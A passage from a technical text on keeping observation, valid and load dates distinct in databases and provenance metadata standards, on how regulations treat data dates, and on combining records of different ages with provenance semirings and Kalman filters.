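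PostgreSQL 19 was supposed to include the `FOR PORTION OF` command, but its developers withdrew the command on 15 September 2026, two months before the release, because it could lose a change when two users split the same period at once. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) reproduces the fault with a racing driver's contract that runs from 2007 to 2013. One user changes the team for 2007 to 2010, while a second user, who wants to change it for 2011 to 2012, has to wait. When the first user finishes, the original row covers only the early years, and the second user's command does not find the new row for the rest. The command changes nothing and gives no error message. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* also shows that both changes survive if the second user first locks the relevant rows with a separate query.

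In the city's table, an inspector's correction could be lost in this way because a clerk was editing an earlier period for the same building. Withdrawing the command does not remove the danger, since a program that splits rows itself can lose a change for the same reason. The release notes for PostgreSQL 19 (PostgreSQL, 2026) list neither `FOR PORTION OF` nor system versioning. They do list new functions that calculate what remains of a period after part of it is removed, which makes it a little easier for programs to split rows themselves.

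As described, XTDB has none of these gaps. Taylor (2025) announced the first stable release of its second version in *Launching XTDB v2* and stated that all its tables are bitemporal. XTDB is still changing, and in August 2026 its developers warned people already running a release candidate of version 2.2.0 about breaking changes, according to Clojurians Log's *xtdb 2026-08-05* (2026).

Automatic dates can also mislead. According to XTDB's *Key concepts*, every table has four built-in date columns, which are hidden unless a query requests them. An engineer who copies all the visible columns into a training table therefore omits all four dates. In version 1 of XTDB, valid time defaulted to load time when the user gave none, so the city's photograph would again seem to contradict the inspector.

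MarkLogic, a document database, can also keep both times, and its documentation lists finance and insurance as industries that need them to comply with regulations. The documentation describes valid time as "when a thing is known in the real world". Read literally, that is closer to an observation time, so two teams could enter different dates in the field.

Many machine learning pipelines read their data from Delta Lake or Apache Iceberg, two formats for very large tables stored as files. Every write creates a new snapshot of the table, and a user can query the table as it was at an earlier time. Snapshots record only the load time, and only for the table as a whole. They protect the July answer against an ordinary update, because the snapshot from before the update still contains "warehouse". But both formats have clean-up commands that by default keep old snapshots only for days. To examine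 a 2023 decision in 2026, a city has to change those settings or, in Iceberg, tag the snapshots it wants to keep. The date of the latest snapshot also doesn't reliably show how fresh the data is, because a maintenance job that only merges small files creates a snapshot too.

| System | Valid time | Load time | Observation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL 18 and 19 | Key constraints, but the user splits periods | Triggers or add-ons | Own column |
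| XTDB | Built in | Built in | Own column |
| MarkLogic | Configurable | Configurable | Own column |
| Delta Lake, Iceberg | Own columns | Snapshots, until clean-up | Own column |

The last column is the same in every row, so a team that buys a bitemporal database still has to record when someone observed each fact.

### Late arrivals, vague dates and time zones

The makers of XTDB point out that data often arrives late or in the wrong order. They joke that every complicated data system ends up containing a slow, faulty half of a bitemporal database. They sell such a database, but the pattern they describe is real. Suppose that on 10 February 2024 the city receives a second aerial image, taken on 3 March 2022, that shows a warehouse. A program that treats the latest arrival as the most recent observation changes the building's record back to a warehouse. A program that compares observation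 times keeps the record of the dwelling and moves the last-confirmed date of the old warehouse period to 3 March 2022.

Users can backdate valid time but not load time, which makes the load history credible in an audit. When an organisation moves to a new database, however, every copied row gets the date of the move as its load time, so the organisation appears to have known nothing before then. The old load times are lost unless someone saves them in ordinary columns. Point-in-time joins, covered in "Building features without losing their dates", depend on those times.

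People often do not know exactly when something changed. If the inspector had learned only that residents arrived in spring 2022, the clerk would have to pick a day for an ordinary date column, probably 1 March. With the two bounds of Clifford and colleagues, the clerk can record that the start lies between 1 March and 31 May. The building is then possibly a dwelling on 1 April 2022 and definitely one on 1 June. A fire crew should treat "possibly" as a reason to search. Any database can store this in two plain columns, one for the earliest start and one for the latest.

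Time zones can shift a date by a day. A photograph taken in New Zealand at 10 a.m. on 10 June 2021 is dated 9 June in UTC, the reference time that most servers use. Dates with no time of day can shift too. A program that stores "1 May 2022" as midnight UTC will display 30 April to a user in New York. It is safer to store moments in UTC together with the name of the local time zone, and calendar dates as plain dates. PostgreSQL's "timestamp with time zone" type does not keep the original zone, despite its name, so the zone needs its own column.

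### Storage and the duty to delete

One correction turned one row into three, which takes little storage when facts seldom change. Confirmations can take more. If the city let a daily meter reading update the last-confirmed date, system versioning would archive 365 nearly identical copies of each building's row every year. Putting confirmations in the separate table of observations avoids this, because each one adds a short row there and leaves the fact's row unchanged.

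Keeping old versions of data can also conflict with privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in certain circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data. Suppose the inspector wrote down the names of the 40 residents and one of them makes such a request. An ordinary deletion in a bitemporal table only marks the row as superseded, and anyone who queries an earlier date will still find the name. Delta Lake and Iceberg also keep the name until the clean-up removes the old files, so a short retention period helps with erasure, although it hinders audits.

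The simplest solution is to keep names out of the history. The bitemporal table then contains the building and the number of residents, and the names go in an ordinary table, where they can be permanently deleted. Where this is impossible, an organisation can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request, though lawyers would need to decide whether that counts as erasure. Either way, the city should record that it erased something and when. Otherwise a later investigator may assume that the incomplete history shows everything the crew could have known.

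## Describing dates and sources in a standard form

The city from the earlier sections can now store when someone observed a fact, when the fact was true and when the record arrived. Suppose it sends its records to the county ambulance service in a file with a column called "date". The service's programmers cannot tell which of the three dates the column holds, and if they guess wrong, the service gets no benefit from the city having kept the dates separate.

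A metadata standard is meant to prevent this by fixing the names and meanings of such fields. There are many because archivists, mapmakers, programmers and lawyers wrote them for different purposes. According to *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024), existing solutions tend to address transparency problems in isolation. None of the standards below requires recording when an individual fact was observed.

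### The inspection as a PROV graph

PROV is the most general of these standards. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of thing. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a building, a file or a single number. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

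Suppose the inspector took notes during the visit on 15 January 2024 and wrote the report two days later, and a program loaded it on 20 January. In PROV-N, the notation W3C designed for human readers, the record looks like this:

```
document
  prefix city <https://city.example/>

  entity(city:building17)
  entity(city:notes)
  entity(city:report)
  entity(city:row, [city:use="dwelling", city:residents=40])

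  activity(city:visit, 2024-01-15T10:00:00, 2024-01-15T11:00:00)
  activity(city:writing)
  activity(city:loading)

  agent(city:inspector, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
  agent(city:loader, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])

  used(city:visit, city:building17, 2024-01-15T10:00:00)
  wasGeneratedBy(city:notes, city:visit, 2024-01-15T11:00:00)
  wasGeneratedBy(city:report, city:writing, 2024-01-17T16:00:00)
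  wasGeneratedBy(city:row, city:loading, 2024-01-20T02:00:00)

  wasDerivedFrom(city:report, city:notes)
  wasDerivedFrom(city:row, city:report)

  wasAssociatedWith(city:visit, city:inspector)
  wasAssociatedWith(city:loading, city:loader)
  wasAttributedTo(city:report, city:inspector)
endDocument
```

The ambulance service can start at the database row and follow the two derivation links back to the report and the notes. The notes came from the visit, and the visit's start and end times give the evidence date.

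Derivation links should be recorded explicitly because a program cannot safely infer them. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it. The activity used the paint and produced a painting, but people would not normally say the painting was derived from that paint. Similarly, a loading program may read 10,000 reports and write 10,000 rows in one night. If the graph only records that the program used the reports and produced the rows, any row could be derived from any report, and its evidence date could be any date in the batch.

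### Generation time is not observation time

The graph contains three generation times, one each for the notes, the report and the row. PROV defines the generation time as the moment when an entity "was completely created". All three are therefore correct, but only the first falls on the day of the observation. A user who looks up the row's generation time gets 20 January, the day the row was loaded. Moreau (2015), one of PROV's editors, pointed out on a W3C mailing list that time is an attribute of generation and not of the entity. Strictly speaking, a row in PROV has no date of its own, only links to events that have dates.

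The difference is larger for the aerial image. Suppose the supplier stitched the picture taken on 10 June 2021 into a finished map on 1 February 2023 and began its PROV record with that map. The earliest date in the graph is then 601 days too late, although every statement in the graph is true.

The term can also refer to valid time. Because an entity has fixed aspects, W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities, and a green traffic light stops existing as an entity when it turns red. The city could likewise describe the building as a warehouse that ended on 1 May 2022 and a dwelling that began that day:

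```
wasInvalidatedBy(city:warehouse17, city:conversion, 2022-05-01T00:00:00)
wasGeneratedBy(city:dwelling17, city:conversion, 2022-05-01T00:00:00)
```

This is a neat way to write down a valid period, but the generation time property now holds the start of a valid period for the dwelling, an observation date for the notes and a load time for the row. A program that collects the generation times and reports the latest as the date of the evidence will usually be wrong.

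To avoid this, the city can give each observation its own activity, as it did for the visit, and label it as an observation so that programs can find it. It can also copy the observation time into an attribute of the row. PROV allows such additions, but the ambulance service will understand them only if both sides use the same names. W3C's vocabulary for sensors, SOSA, already has a name for the observation time, "phenomenonTime".

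All times in PROV are optional, so a valid graph may contain no dates. Describing one row took 18 statements, so a large table needs too many to write by hand, but programs can produce them. W3C's *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization* (2024) proposes a form of PROV in JSON-LD, a format that web software can easily read. It is a submission from a member organisation, which W3C has published but not made a standard. Other standards bodies have adapted PROV to their fields, including HL7, whose rules for AI-made health data are discussed in "Stating the date of the evidence in a model's output".

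### The Data & Trust Alliance fields

The Data & Trust Alliance is a consortium of large companies, including IBM, Walmart and Pfizer. Its standards are a list of fields that describe a whole dataset, and are much simpler than PROV. The *Data and Trust Alliance Release* (2023) introduced them as a proposal by experts from 19 enterprises. Version 1.0.0 followed in 2024, after tests with more than 50 organisations, according to CMS Critic. The standards help a company decide whether it can buy or use a dataset, but the alliance considers them less applicable to language models trained on text from the public web.

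AI Alliance's *Dataset Specification*, a template from a separate group that promotes open AI, adopts the fields and marks which ones are mandatory. Three of them hold dates:

- The *dataset issue date* is when someone compiled or created the dataset. It is mandatory.
- The *date of the previously issued version* is optional.
- The *range of dates for data generation* is the span of time in which the data "was collected or generated". It is mandatory.

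For lineage, each dataset has a unique metadata identifier, and a field called "source metadata for dataset" links to the descriptions of the datasets it came from. Other fields record the issuer, the place of origin and the method used to produce the data.

The range is the closest of the three to an observation time, but "collected or generated" could be seriously misread. A clerk could reasonably argue that the city collected the aerial image when it bought it in 2023, and the range would then start two years after the camera took the picture. The issue date is an even worse guide to the data's age. Under the AI Alliance's rules, anyone who filters or cleans a dataset has to give the result a new identifier and issue date. If the city removes duplicates from its table tomorrow, the table gets tomorrow's date. The range can stay the same, and a user who sees both fields will notice that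 the new dataset contains old data.

Surprisingly, the alliance's 2023 release states that generation date was the only one of its eight proposed standards that metadata already contained consistently. The release gives no survey or count to support this. Most datasets may well come with a date of some kind, but it may not be the date when someone observed the contents.

### The OASIS draft

OASIS, a standards organisation for information technology, took over the work in 2025. OASIS (2025) named Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat as founding sponsors of the new committee. Its charter, in OASIS's *Call for Participation*, promised tags "down to database, table, and column levels" and a finished standard by late 2025. (OASIS separates the project from C2PA, the system of signatures behind content credentials, which it describes as focused on images.)

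The committee started from the alliance's schema, which is outlined in OASIS's *Naming for DP Model and Specification* (2025) and has three branches called source, provenance and use. The provenance branch contains a "generation-period" along with the data's format, method, origin and geography. The use branch is more than twice as large and includes consent, copyright, patents and the countries where the data may be stored. That balance reflects the purpose of the alliance's standards, since a lawyer clearing a purchase needs the use information more than the provenance information. In the same discussion, Stefan Hagen, later one of the draft's editors, listed questions that the metadata should answer, including when the dataset last changed and whether it is the latest version, but not how old its observations are.

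The schedule slipped, and at the end of April 2026 Bobbitt (2026), in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, asked the committee's eight voting members to approve a first draft. Six approved it, one more than required. Three of the six work for Cisco, two for Blue Street Data and one for IBM, which is a narrow range of companies for a standard meant to serve all industries.

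The draft is dated 7 May 2026, and OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) gave the public until 12 June to comment. OASIS's *Receipt of dps-prov-meta-0-1-csdpr-01 feedback from Thomas Schmidt* (2026) shows that an editor acknowledged comments on 30 May, a week after they arrived. No later stage appears to be public as of early December. The committee can still change the fields, and it has to approve a committee specification before OASIS members can vote on a full standard. An organisation that needs a stable version now is probably better off with the alliance's version 1.0.0.

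### Catalogues, maps, software and job logs

Croissant comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for AI benchmarks. It describes a dataset in enough detail for machine learning software to load it. The publication date is mandatory, the creation and modification dates are recommended, and an extension adds the data collection period. Croissant also describes each column and its type, so other programs can identify which column holds a date.

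SPDX is a standard for listing the components of a piece of software. Version 3.0 added a profile for datasets, which requires a build date and a release date. The profile also has an optional field for the date after which users should reassess whether they can still use the dataset. Few standards have a field like this. It would suit the city's table of occupied buildings, although someone would have to choose the date.

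DCAT is W3C's vocabulary for data catalogues, and many government portals use it. It has separate fields for the date of issue, the last modification and the period the data covers, all optional. The date of issue often misleads. In an example from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office, staff compile a dataset in April 2015 and publish it in July, so the issue date is July. The British guidance *Recording metadata to describe critical data assets* tells civil servants to record when they created a dataset, to help users judge whether it is valid and relevant. It also recommends a field for the period covered, which users need as well because a dataset created today can contain records that are ten years old.

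ISO 19115 is the international standard for geographic data. *Provenance Recommendations*, from ESIP, a federation of Earth science organisations, lists the standard's main lineage elements: a written statement about sources and processing, the scope the statement covers, and the individual processing steps. A step can have a date, and the scope can be as small as a single mapped object. An aerial survey company could therefore state which photograph it used for a particular building.

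Translating one standard into another can change the meaning of a date. ISO 19115 has a field for the dates of the metadata record, which describes the data. OpenWork's *Metadata Date Info* matches this field to "issued" and "modified" in DCAT, to publish and update dates in several other catalogues, and to an accession date in a format for research collections. DCAT uses "issued" and "modified" for both a dataset and its catalogue entry. If a converter attaches the record's dates to the dataset, correcting a typo in the description makes the data look new.

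DataCite, which registers permanent identifiers for research data, has a type of date that the others lack. OpenAIRE's *Publication Date (M, 1)* describes it as the date or range "during which the dataset or resource is accurate". This is a valid time for an entire dataset, which would work for a price list. But the city's buildings change owners and uses at different times, so no single range would be right for all of them.

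OpenLineage differs in that programs write its records while they run. Each time a job starts, finishes or fails, the software sends an event with the time, the job, and the datasets it read and wrote. An optional part shows which input columns went into which output columns. The time is mandatory and reliable, but it describes the job rather than the data. If a job copies the 2021 photograph's label into a new table every night, the latest event will give the time of last night's copy. Darapaneni and colleagues treat this kind of lineage as the first stage of a chain that continues through the model to a decision and the action that follows it.

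| Standard | Dates it can carry | Mandatory dates | What they attach to |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | Start and end of activities; generation, use and invalidation of entities | None | Anything, down to one value |
| Data & Trust Alliance 1.0.0 | Issue, previous issue, range of data generation | Issue and range | Dataset |
| Croissant | Publication, creation, modification; collection period in an extension | Publication | Dataset |
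| SPDX 3.0 dataset profile | Build, release, date for reassessment | Build and release | Dataset |
| DCAT | Issue, modification, period covered | None | Dataset or one of its files |
| ISO 19115 | Metadata record, resource, period covered, processing steps | Creation of the metadata record | Dataset, or a smaller part named in the scope |
| DataCite | Publication, creation, update, validity and others | Year of publication | Dataset |
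| OpenLineage | Event time, scheduled time of a job | Event time | One run of a job |

In five of the eight rows, the only mandatory dates are for when a dataset or its description was made or published. Two rows have no mandatory date, including PROV, which can record the most about a single value. Only the Data & Trust Alliance requires a date about the data's content, and that date applies to the whole dataset.

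### Evidence from trials and adoption

The best-known figures come from IBM, which helped write the alliance's standards and later sponsored the OASIS committee. According to an IBM report cited in the committee's charter, the time needed to clear a dataset for use fell by 58% for third-party data and 62% for IBM's own data.

These effects are large, but it is hard to know how much of them the standards caused. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024), an earlier account of the tests, reports faster reviews without giving numbers. It acknowledges that simultaneous changes to technology and processes contributed to the improvement, and it describes no comparison group. Clearance time also measures how quickly reviewers can approve a dataset, and a reviewer who trusts a wrong date will approve it at least as quickly.

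In the tests, IBM asked dataset developers and researchers with different levels of experience to fill in the fields for several kinds of data, and its ethics experts checked the answers. Difficulties generally came from the wording of the standards and the guidance, not from a lack of expertise. IBM also found that public provenance information was sometimes wrong or missing, so staff had to follow up by hand.

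Outsiders cannot easily check what happened at the other companies. Podnar (2025) told the OASIS committee in *Use cases and data source mapping* that data values from the alliance's members were under a non-disclosure agreement and would need significant scrubbing before anyone could share them.

Evidence that these standards are used is easier to find than evidence that they help. *How permanent are metadata for research data?* (2024) reports that DataCite has tracked changes to its metadata since 10 March 2019 in a form that follows PROV. The service is public and uses PROV to record who changed a dataset's description and when, but these records give little information about the age of the data. Hugging Face, Kaggle and other platforms automatically produce Croissant descriptions for a very large number of datasets. This saves people from filling in forms, but the software can only copy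 the dates it has, and these seldom include the observation time.

No published trial seems to have measured whether people who receive these fields judge the age of evidence more accurately or make better decisions. Such a trial would be the most relevant test and would not be very difficult to run.

### What the law asks for

**Article 10 of the EU AI Act** covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. Providers must follow suitable practices for how they collect data and for its origin. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. The article does not require any particular date, but a regulator could still argue that ten-year-old training data is not representative of today's buildings.

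Under the Act, systems that dispatch fire crews or prioritise emergency calls are high-risk. If the city were in the EU and used its model for this, Article 10 would apply to the thousands of past cases the model was trained on. It would not cover the 2021 photograph, which is an input rather than training data. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, again without mentioning dates. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so none of this would apply to a targeting system.

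Article 10 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

**The EU's template for summaries of training content** applies to providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Providers must give the month and year in which they last acquired training data, and the first and last month in which their crawlers collected web pages. The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their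 summaries.

**California's AB 2013**, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of their training datasets, including for systems released as far back as 2022. The summary must give the period of data collection, with a notice if collection is continuing, and the dates when the developer first used the datasets in development. The AI company xAI sued to stop the law, and in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend it while the case continued. The law would not apply to a model that only classifies buildings as occupied or empty, because such a model does not generate content.

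Under both the EU template and the California law, developers report when the data was collected. A crawler that visits a website in March 2025 may collect a page from 2009, and the developer can truthfully report March 2025. The laws give the public a rough idea of what data a model may have been trained on. They were written mainly to address copyright and transparency, and a developer can comply fully without knowing the observation time of anything in the training data.

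### Can a date for a whole dataset tell anyone the age of one fact?

Most of these fields are largely useless to someone who only wants to know how old the figure of 40 residents is. The alliance's range for the three records about the building would run from 10 June 2021 to 1 September 2026. On 1 October 2026, the ambulance service could work out only that the figure is between 30 and 1,939 days old, when it is actually 990 days old. The problem gets worse as the dataset grows, because any record older or newer than the rest widens the range. The reported warnings about the target list in the Minab case may have had the same weakness.

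The companies that wrote the standards could reply that they intended the date range to help people decide whether to use a dataset at all. A bank offered a dataset of loans from 2009 to 2012 can see that it contains no recent borrowers and turn it down without knowing the date of each loan. The range is also precise when all the data comes from the same short period, such as a single satellite pass.

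Splitting a dataset makes the date range more useful. If the city grouped its records by month of observation and described each file separately, each range would give a record's observation date to within a month. The period from June 2021 to September 2026 would need 64 files and 64 descriptions. A program could handle that many, but they would be a nuisance for anyone who wants to search the whole table.

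The column-level tags in OASIS's charter could show that the column for residents has different dates from the column for roof shape. But a single tag covers the residents column for thousands of buildings, so it can't show which numbers inspectors counted and which were estimated from meters.

A simpler approach is to put the observation time in an ordinary column and use the standard to explain what the column means. Croissant can describe such a column, and even a sentence in the dataset's description would be a great improvement on a column called "date". The range then becomes a useful check, because if a row's observation time falls outside it, either the row or the range is wrong. For the few facts on which lives depend, such as whether people sleep in a building, the city can add a PROV graph that leads back to the visit. The graph takes 18 statements per row, and most rows do not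 need it.

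## Combining sources of different ages

The city can now send an observation time with each record, but a fire crew sees one line on a screen, such as "Occupied: yes, about 20 people", which a program computes from several records of different ages. Somebody has to decide what date to put on that line and how much weight to give the January 2024 inspection relative to the September 2026 meter reading.

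### The date of a combined result

Suppose the program reports a building as occupied in either of two cases. The aerial image shows a building at the address and an inspector found people living there, or the meter shows the consumption of a household:

(image and inspection) or meter

The route on the left needs both records, so its evidence is only as recent as the older one, the image of 10 June 2021. The meter reading is enough by itself and dates from 1 September 2026. Since either route will do, the conclusion can take the newer date:

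max(min(10 June 2021, 15 January 2024), 1 September 2026) = 1 September 2026

If the electricity company withdraws its reading as faulty, only the other route remains and the date falls back to 10 June 2021.

This rule is a special case of a theory from *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007), in which every row of a database has a tag. A query multiplies the tags of rows it uses jointly, as in a join, and adds the tags of rows that independently lead to the same result. The tags must form a *commutative semiring*, which means that addition and multiplication follow the usual rules of school algebra, but subtraction and division need not exist.

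Addition and multiplication work differently for different kinds of tag. One of their examples, the fuzzy semiring, consists of the numbers from 0 to 1, with the maximum as addition and the minimum as multiplication. Dates work the same way if the calendar has two extra values. "Never" serves as zero and marks a missing record. "Always current" serves as one and suits data that nobody needs to observe again, such as a table for converting feet to metres. To withdraw the meter reading, the program changes its tag to "never".

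Later papers use other tags. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) uses security levels, and the tags in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) include the time periods that temporal databases store.

| Tag on each record | Records used jointly | Alternative routes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Multiply | Add |
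| Observation time | Take the older | Take the newer |
| Security level | Take the stricter | Take the looser |
| Valid time | Keep the overlap | Combine the periods |

Databases rearrange queries to run them faster. Green and colleagues proved that the standard rearrangements leave the tags unchanged if and only if the tags form a commutative semiring. A conclusion therefore keeps the same date when the database joins two tables in a different order.

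A home-made rule can easily give misleading dates. If the city always used the oldest date of any input, it would date the conclusion to June 2021 even with the meter reading. Deleting the old image would then make the conclusion look more recent, although nobody had observed anything new.

A plain list of inputs is not enough to work out the date. The list "image, inspection, meter" is the same whether the meter alone is enough or the program needs all three, but the correct date is 1 September 2026 in the first case and 10 June 2021 in the second. Green and colleagues criticise an older form of provenance for the same problem. In their example, two results have the same list of two source rows, although one follows from the first row alone and the other from the second row alone.

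They recommend storing the formula, here image × inspection + meter. They also proved that evaluating it later gives the same answer as running the query with the final tags. The city can use one stored formula to compute a date, a security level or the effect of withdrawing a record. ProvSQL, an add-on for PostgreSQL, has a function, `sr_how`, that returns such a formula for a query result, according to the manual on PGXN, which distributes PostgreSQL add-ons.

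The rule's main weakness is that the newest route may also be the least reliable. A freezer running in an empty building could produce the meter reading, and the crew would then see a recent date on a false conclusion. A cautious city could require the inspection and the meter reading to agree, and would then date the conclusion 15 January 2024.

### Totals and averages

Sums do not fit this scheme. Amsterdamer and colleagues use the example of a department whose three employees earn 20, 10 and 15. The total depends on which of the three rows exist, so a database that tags only rows would need a separate result for every combination. That makes seven results for three employees and more than a million for twenty. Their solution is to attach the tags to the values inside the sum:

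p₁ ⊗ 20 + p₂ ⊗ 10 + p₃ ⊗ 15

The symbol ⊗ ties each salary to the tag of its row. The expression grows far more slowly than the number of combinations.

The city has this problem when it adds up the residents of a street. Suppose inspectors counted 40 people in one building in 2024, 12 in another in 2026 and 3 in a third in 2009. The total of 55 uses all three rows, so the date rule gives 2009. That date is correct but not very helpful, since only 3 of the 55 people were counted that year. If the city keeps the expression, it can report that 52 of the 55 were counted in 2024 or later.

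Queries with conditions on totals, such as one for all streets with more than 50 residents, are harder still because whether a street belongs in the answer depends on which rows exist. Amsterdamer and colleagues leave the comparison in the tag as an unevaluated expression, and so did ProvSQL until this year. Sen and colleagues replaced that expression with a definition that produces an actual tag, and they give computer-checked proofs for nearly all their results. The proofs exposed errors in two earlier papers, which suggests that intuition about how these tags behave is unreliable.

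For conditions on a count, such as "exactly two sources", the new definition matches an older way of writing the same query if the tags satisfy two requirements. Dates fail one of them, as do security levels, which have the same structure. A city that uses such conditions should therefore test whether both versions of a query return the same date.

### How much an old source should count

The inspector counted 40 people in the building, and the meter reading suggests 10. The date rule does not settle how many there are. The formula from the first section estimates how likely a stored value is to still be valid, but it does not give a number to use instead.

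A Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through inaccurate measurements. It needs each source's *variance*, which is its average squared error. For example, if the inspection has a variance of 4 and the meter has a variance of 100, the inspection is typically off by 2 people and the meter by 10.

People move in and out after an inspection. The simplest assumption is that the number of residents drifts at random, with changes that are independent from day to day and have a variance of *q* per day. Independent variances add up, so an estimate with variance *P* becomes less certain after *d* days:

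variance after *d* days = P + q × d

The estimate itself stays at 40, because the model treats arrivals and departures as equally likely.

When a new measurement arrives, the filter takes a weighted average. If *K* is the weight of the measurement and *R* its variance, then:

new estimate = (1 − K) × old estimate + K × measurement

new variance = (1 − K)² × P + K² × R

The second line assumes that the two errors are independent. The best weight makes the new variance as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to *K* to zero gives:

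K = P / (P + R)

new variance = P × R / (P + R)

The last formula is equivalent to adding the *precisions*, which are the inverses of the variances. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives an example that combines a position estimate with a variance of 4 and a satellite fix with a variance of 1. The precisions are 0.25 and 1, which add up to 1.25, so the new variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

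With q = 0.2, the calculation for the city's building has three steps:

1. From the inspection to the meter reading is 960 days. The estimate stays at 40 and its variance grows from 4 to 4 + 0.2 × 960 = 196.
2. The meter gets a weight of 196 / 296, or 66%. The estimate falls to 20.1 and the variance to 66.2.
3. From the reading to 1 October is another 30 days, which raises the variance to 72.2.

The crew can therefore expect about 20 people, with a typical error of 8.5. A program that ignores the ages gives the meter a weight of only 4% and reports 38.8 people, which is much closer to the old count. Its variance of 3.8 makes the typical error appear to be only about 2.

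A program that ignores the ages of its sources can also raise a false alarm. The sources differ by 30 people, which is 2.9 times the typical difference if nothing has changed since 2024, so an analyst might conclude that one of them is broken. Once the model allows for people moving over 960 days, the gap is only 1.7 times the typical difference.

The drift rate matters a great deal, and the city could estimate it from buildings that inspectors visited twice. If the visits were a year apart, the average squared difference between the counts should be 2 × 4 + 365 × q, so an average of 81 would give q = 0.2.

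Even with a good rate, random drift is not a realistic model of how occupancy changes. If a landlord evicts everyone on one day, the building goes from 40 people to none without passing through 20. The filter's combined estimate of 20.1 may then be wrong whichever source is right, and a crew would be better off knowing that the building may hold either 10 people or 40.

### Why an average date misleads

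Averaging the ages with the same weights as the head counts gives a misleading date. The inspection has a weight of 34% and an age of 990 days, and the meter has a weight of 66% and an age of 30 days. The weighted mean is 354 days, which corresponds to 12 October 2025. Nobody observed anything about the building on that day, but a crew that reads "evidence from October 2025" will think the evidence comes from a visit or a picture taken last autumn.

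This average also depends on the drift rate:

| q per day | People | Variance | Weighted mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8 | 3.8 | 953 days |
| 0.02 | 34.4 | 19.4 | 809 days |
| 0.2 | 20.1 | 72.2 | 354 days |
| 2 | 11.5 | 155.1 | 77 days |

All four rows use the same two observations. An analyst who raises *q* makes the evidence look younger while the estimate becomes less certain.

Keeping both dates with their weights is better. If there is room for only one date, the date rule gives 15 January 2024 for the number of people, because the calculation needs both sources. "Occupied" can still be dated 1 September 2026, so two facts on the same line may have different dates.

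### Measurements that arrive late

The calculation above assumed that the records arrived in the order of observation. Now suppose that on 20 September 2026 the city finds a forgotten report of an inspector's visit on 5 March 2026. The inspector counted 12 people, again with a variance of 4. The filter has already used the meter reading, which was taken after that visit.

If the program treats the report as an observation made on 20 September, its estimate for 1 October is 12.4 people, with a variance of 6.0. The correct method is to return to the state before 5 March, add the inspection and then apply the meter reading again. This gives 11.9 people and a variance of 34.5. The estimates barely differ, but using the arrival date makes the typical error look like 2.4 people when it is 5.9.

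Replaying requires the program to keep its old states or measurements. Without them, it has to work backwards from the latest estimate. Bar-Shalom (2000) explains in *Update with out-of-sequence measurements in tracking* that this is harder than predicting forwards because the present state already includes past drift but is independent of future drift.

In the city's case, the estimate for 1 September was 20.1. The meter had lowered the estimate from 40, and some of that fall probably happened after March, so the best estimate for 5 March is higher, at 23.8. Earlier methods accounted for past drift only partially. Bar-Shalom derived an exact update, which avoids the replay and gives the same 11.9 people here. A journal version followed in 2002.

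In robotics the delays are much shorter, but the problem is the same. *FusionCore* (2026), a program for locating robots, handles satellite positions that arrive 50 to 200 milliseconds late. It keeps one second of motion data, goes back to the stored state closest to the measurement time, applies the position and replays the motion data. *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* (2025) describes a filter that compares each measurement's timestamp with its own current time. The filter retrieves a stored state if the measurement is older, and first predicts forward if it is newer.

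Underwater vehicles wait longer because they exchange positions by sound. *An Asynchronous Two-Speed Kalman Filter for Real-Time UUV Cooperative Navigation* (2026) treats an arriving signal as a measurement of where the vehicle was when the signal originated. The vehicle needs an estimate about 100 times a second to control its thrusters, so the design separates this fast estimate from the slower work of adding late signals.

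Another approach is to interpolate all measurements to a common time. *IMU-Preintegrated Radar Factors for Asynchronous Radar-LiDAR-Inertial SLAM* (2025) notes that this saves computation but may misrepresent motion that does not follow a straight line. Interpolation also creates values for moments when no sensor measured anything, so these values should keep the timestamps of the original measurements.

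The city has an easier task than any of these machines. If it keeps the separate table of observations described earlier, it can sort the table by observation time and rerun the filter from the beginning.

### Stale inputs in a trained model

A Kalman filter contains an explicit assumption about how fast the world changes, whereas a neural network has to learn this from its training examples. In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) at Zoox, a driverless car company, tested what happens when a network doesn't learn this. Their network combines data from cameras, radar and laser scanners to detect other road users.

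The team trained two versions of the network, both of which received the time difference between the camera image and each laser or radar point. They trained one version only on synchronised data and the other also on deliberately mistimed data, with about one mistimed example for every 80 ordinary ones. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that were correct with the share of real objects that the network found.

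| Test | Training | Cyclists | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors synchronised | Synchronised only | 32.1% | 52.8% | 28.2% |
| Camera 100 ms late | Synchronised only | 14.1% | 36.6% | 6.3% |
| Camera 100 ms late | With mistimed data | 32.1% | 52.1% | 26.8% |
| Camera switched off | Synchronised only | 30.9% | 52.9% | 30.1% |

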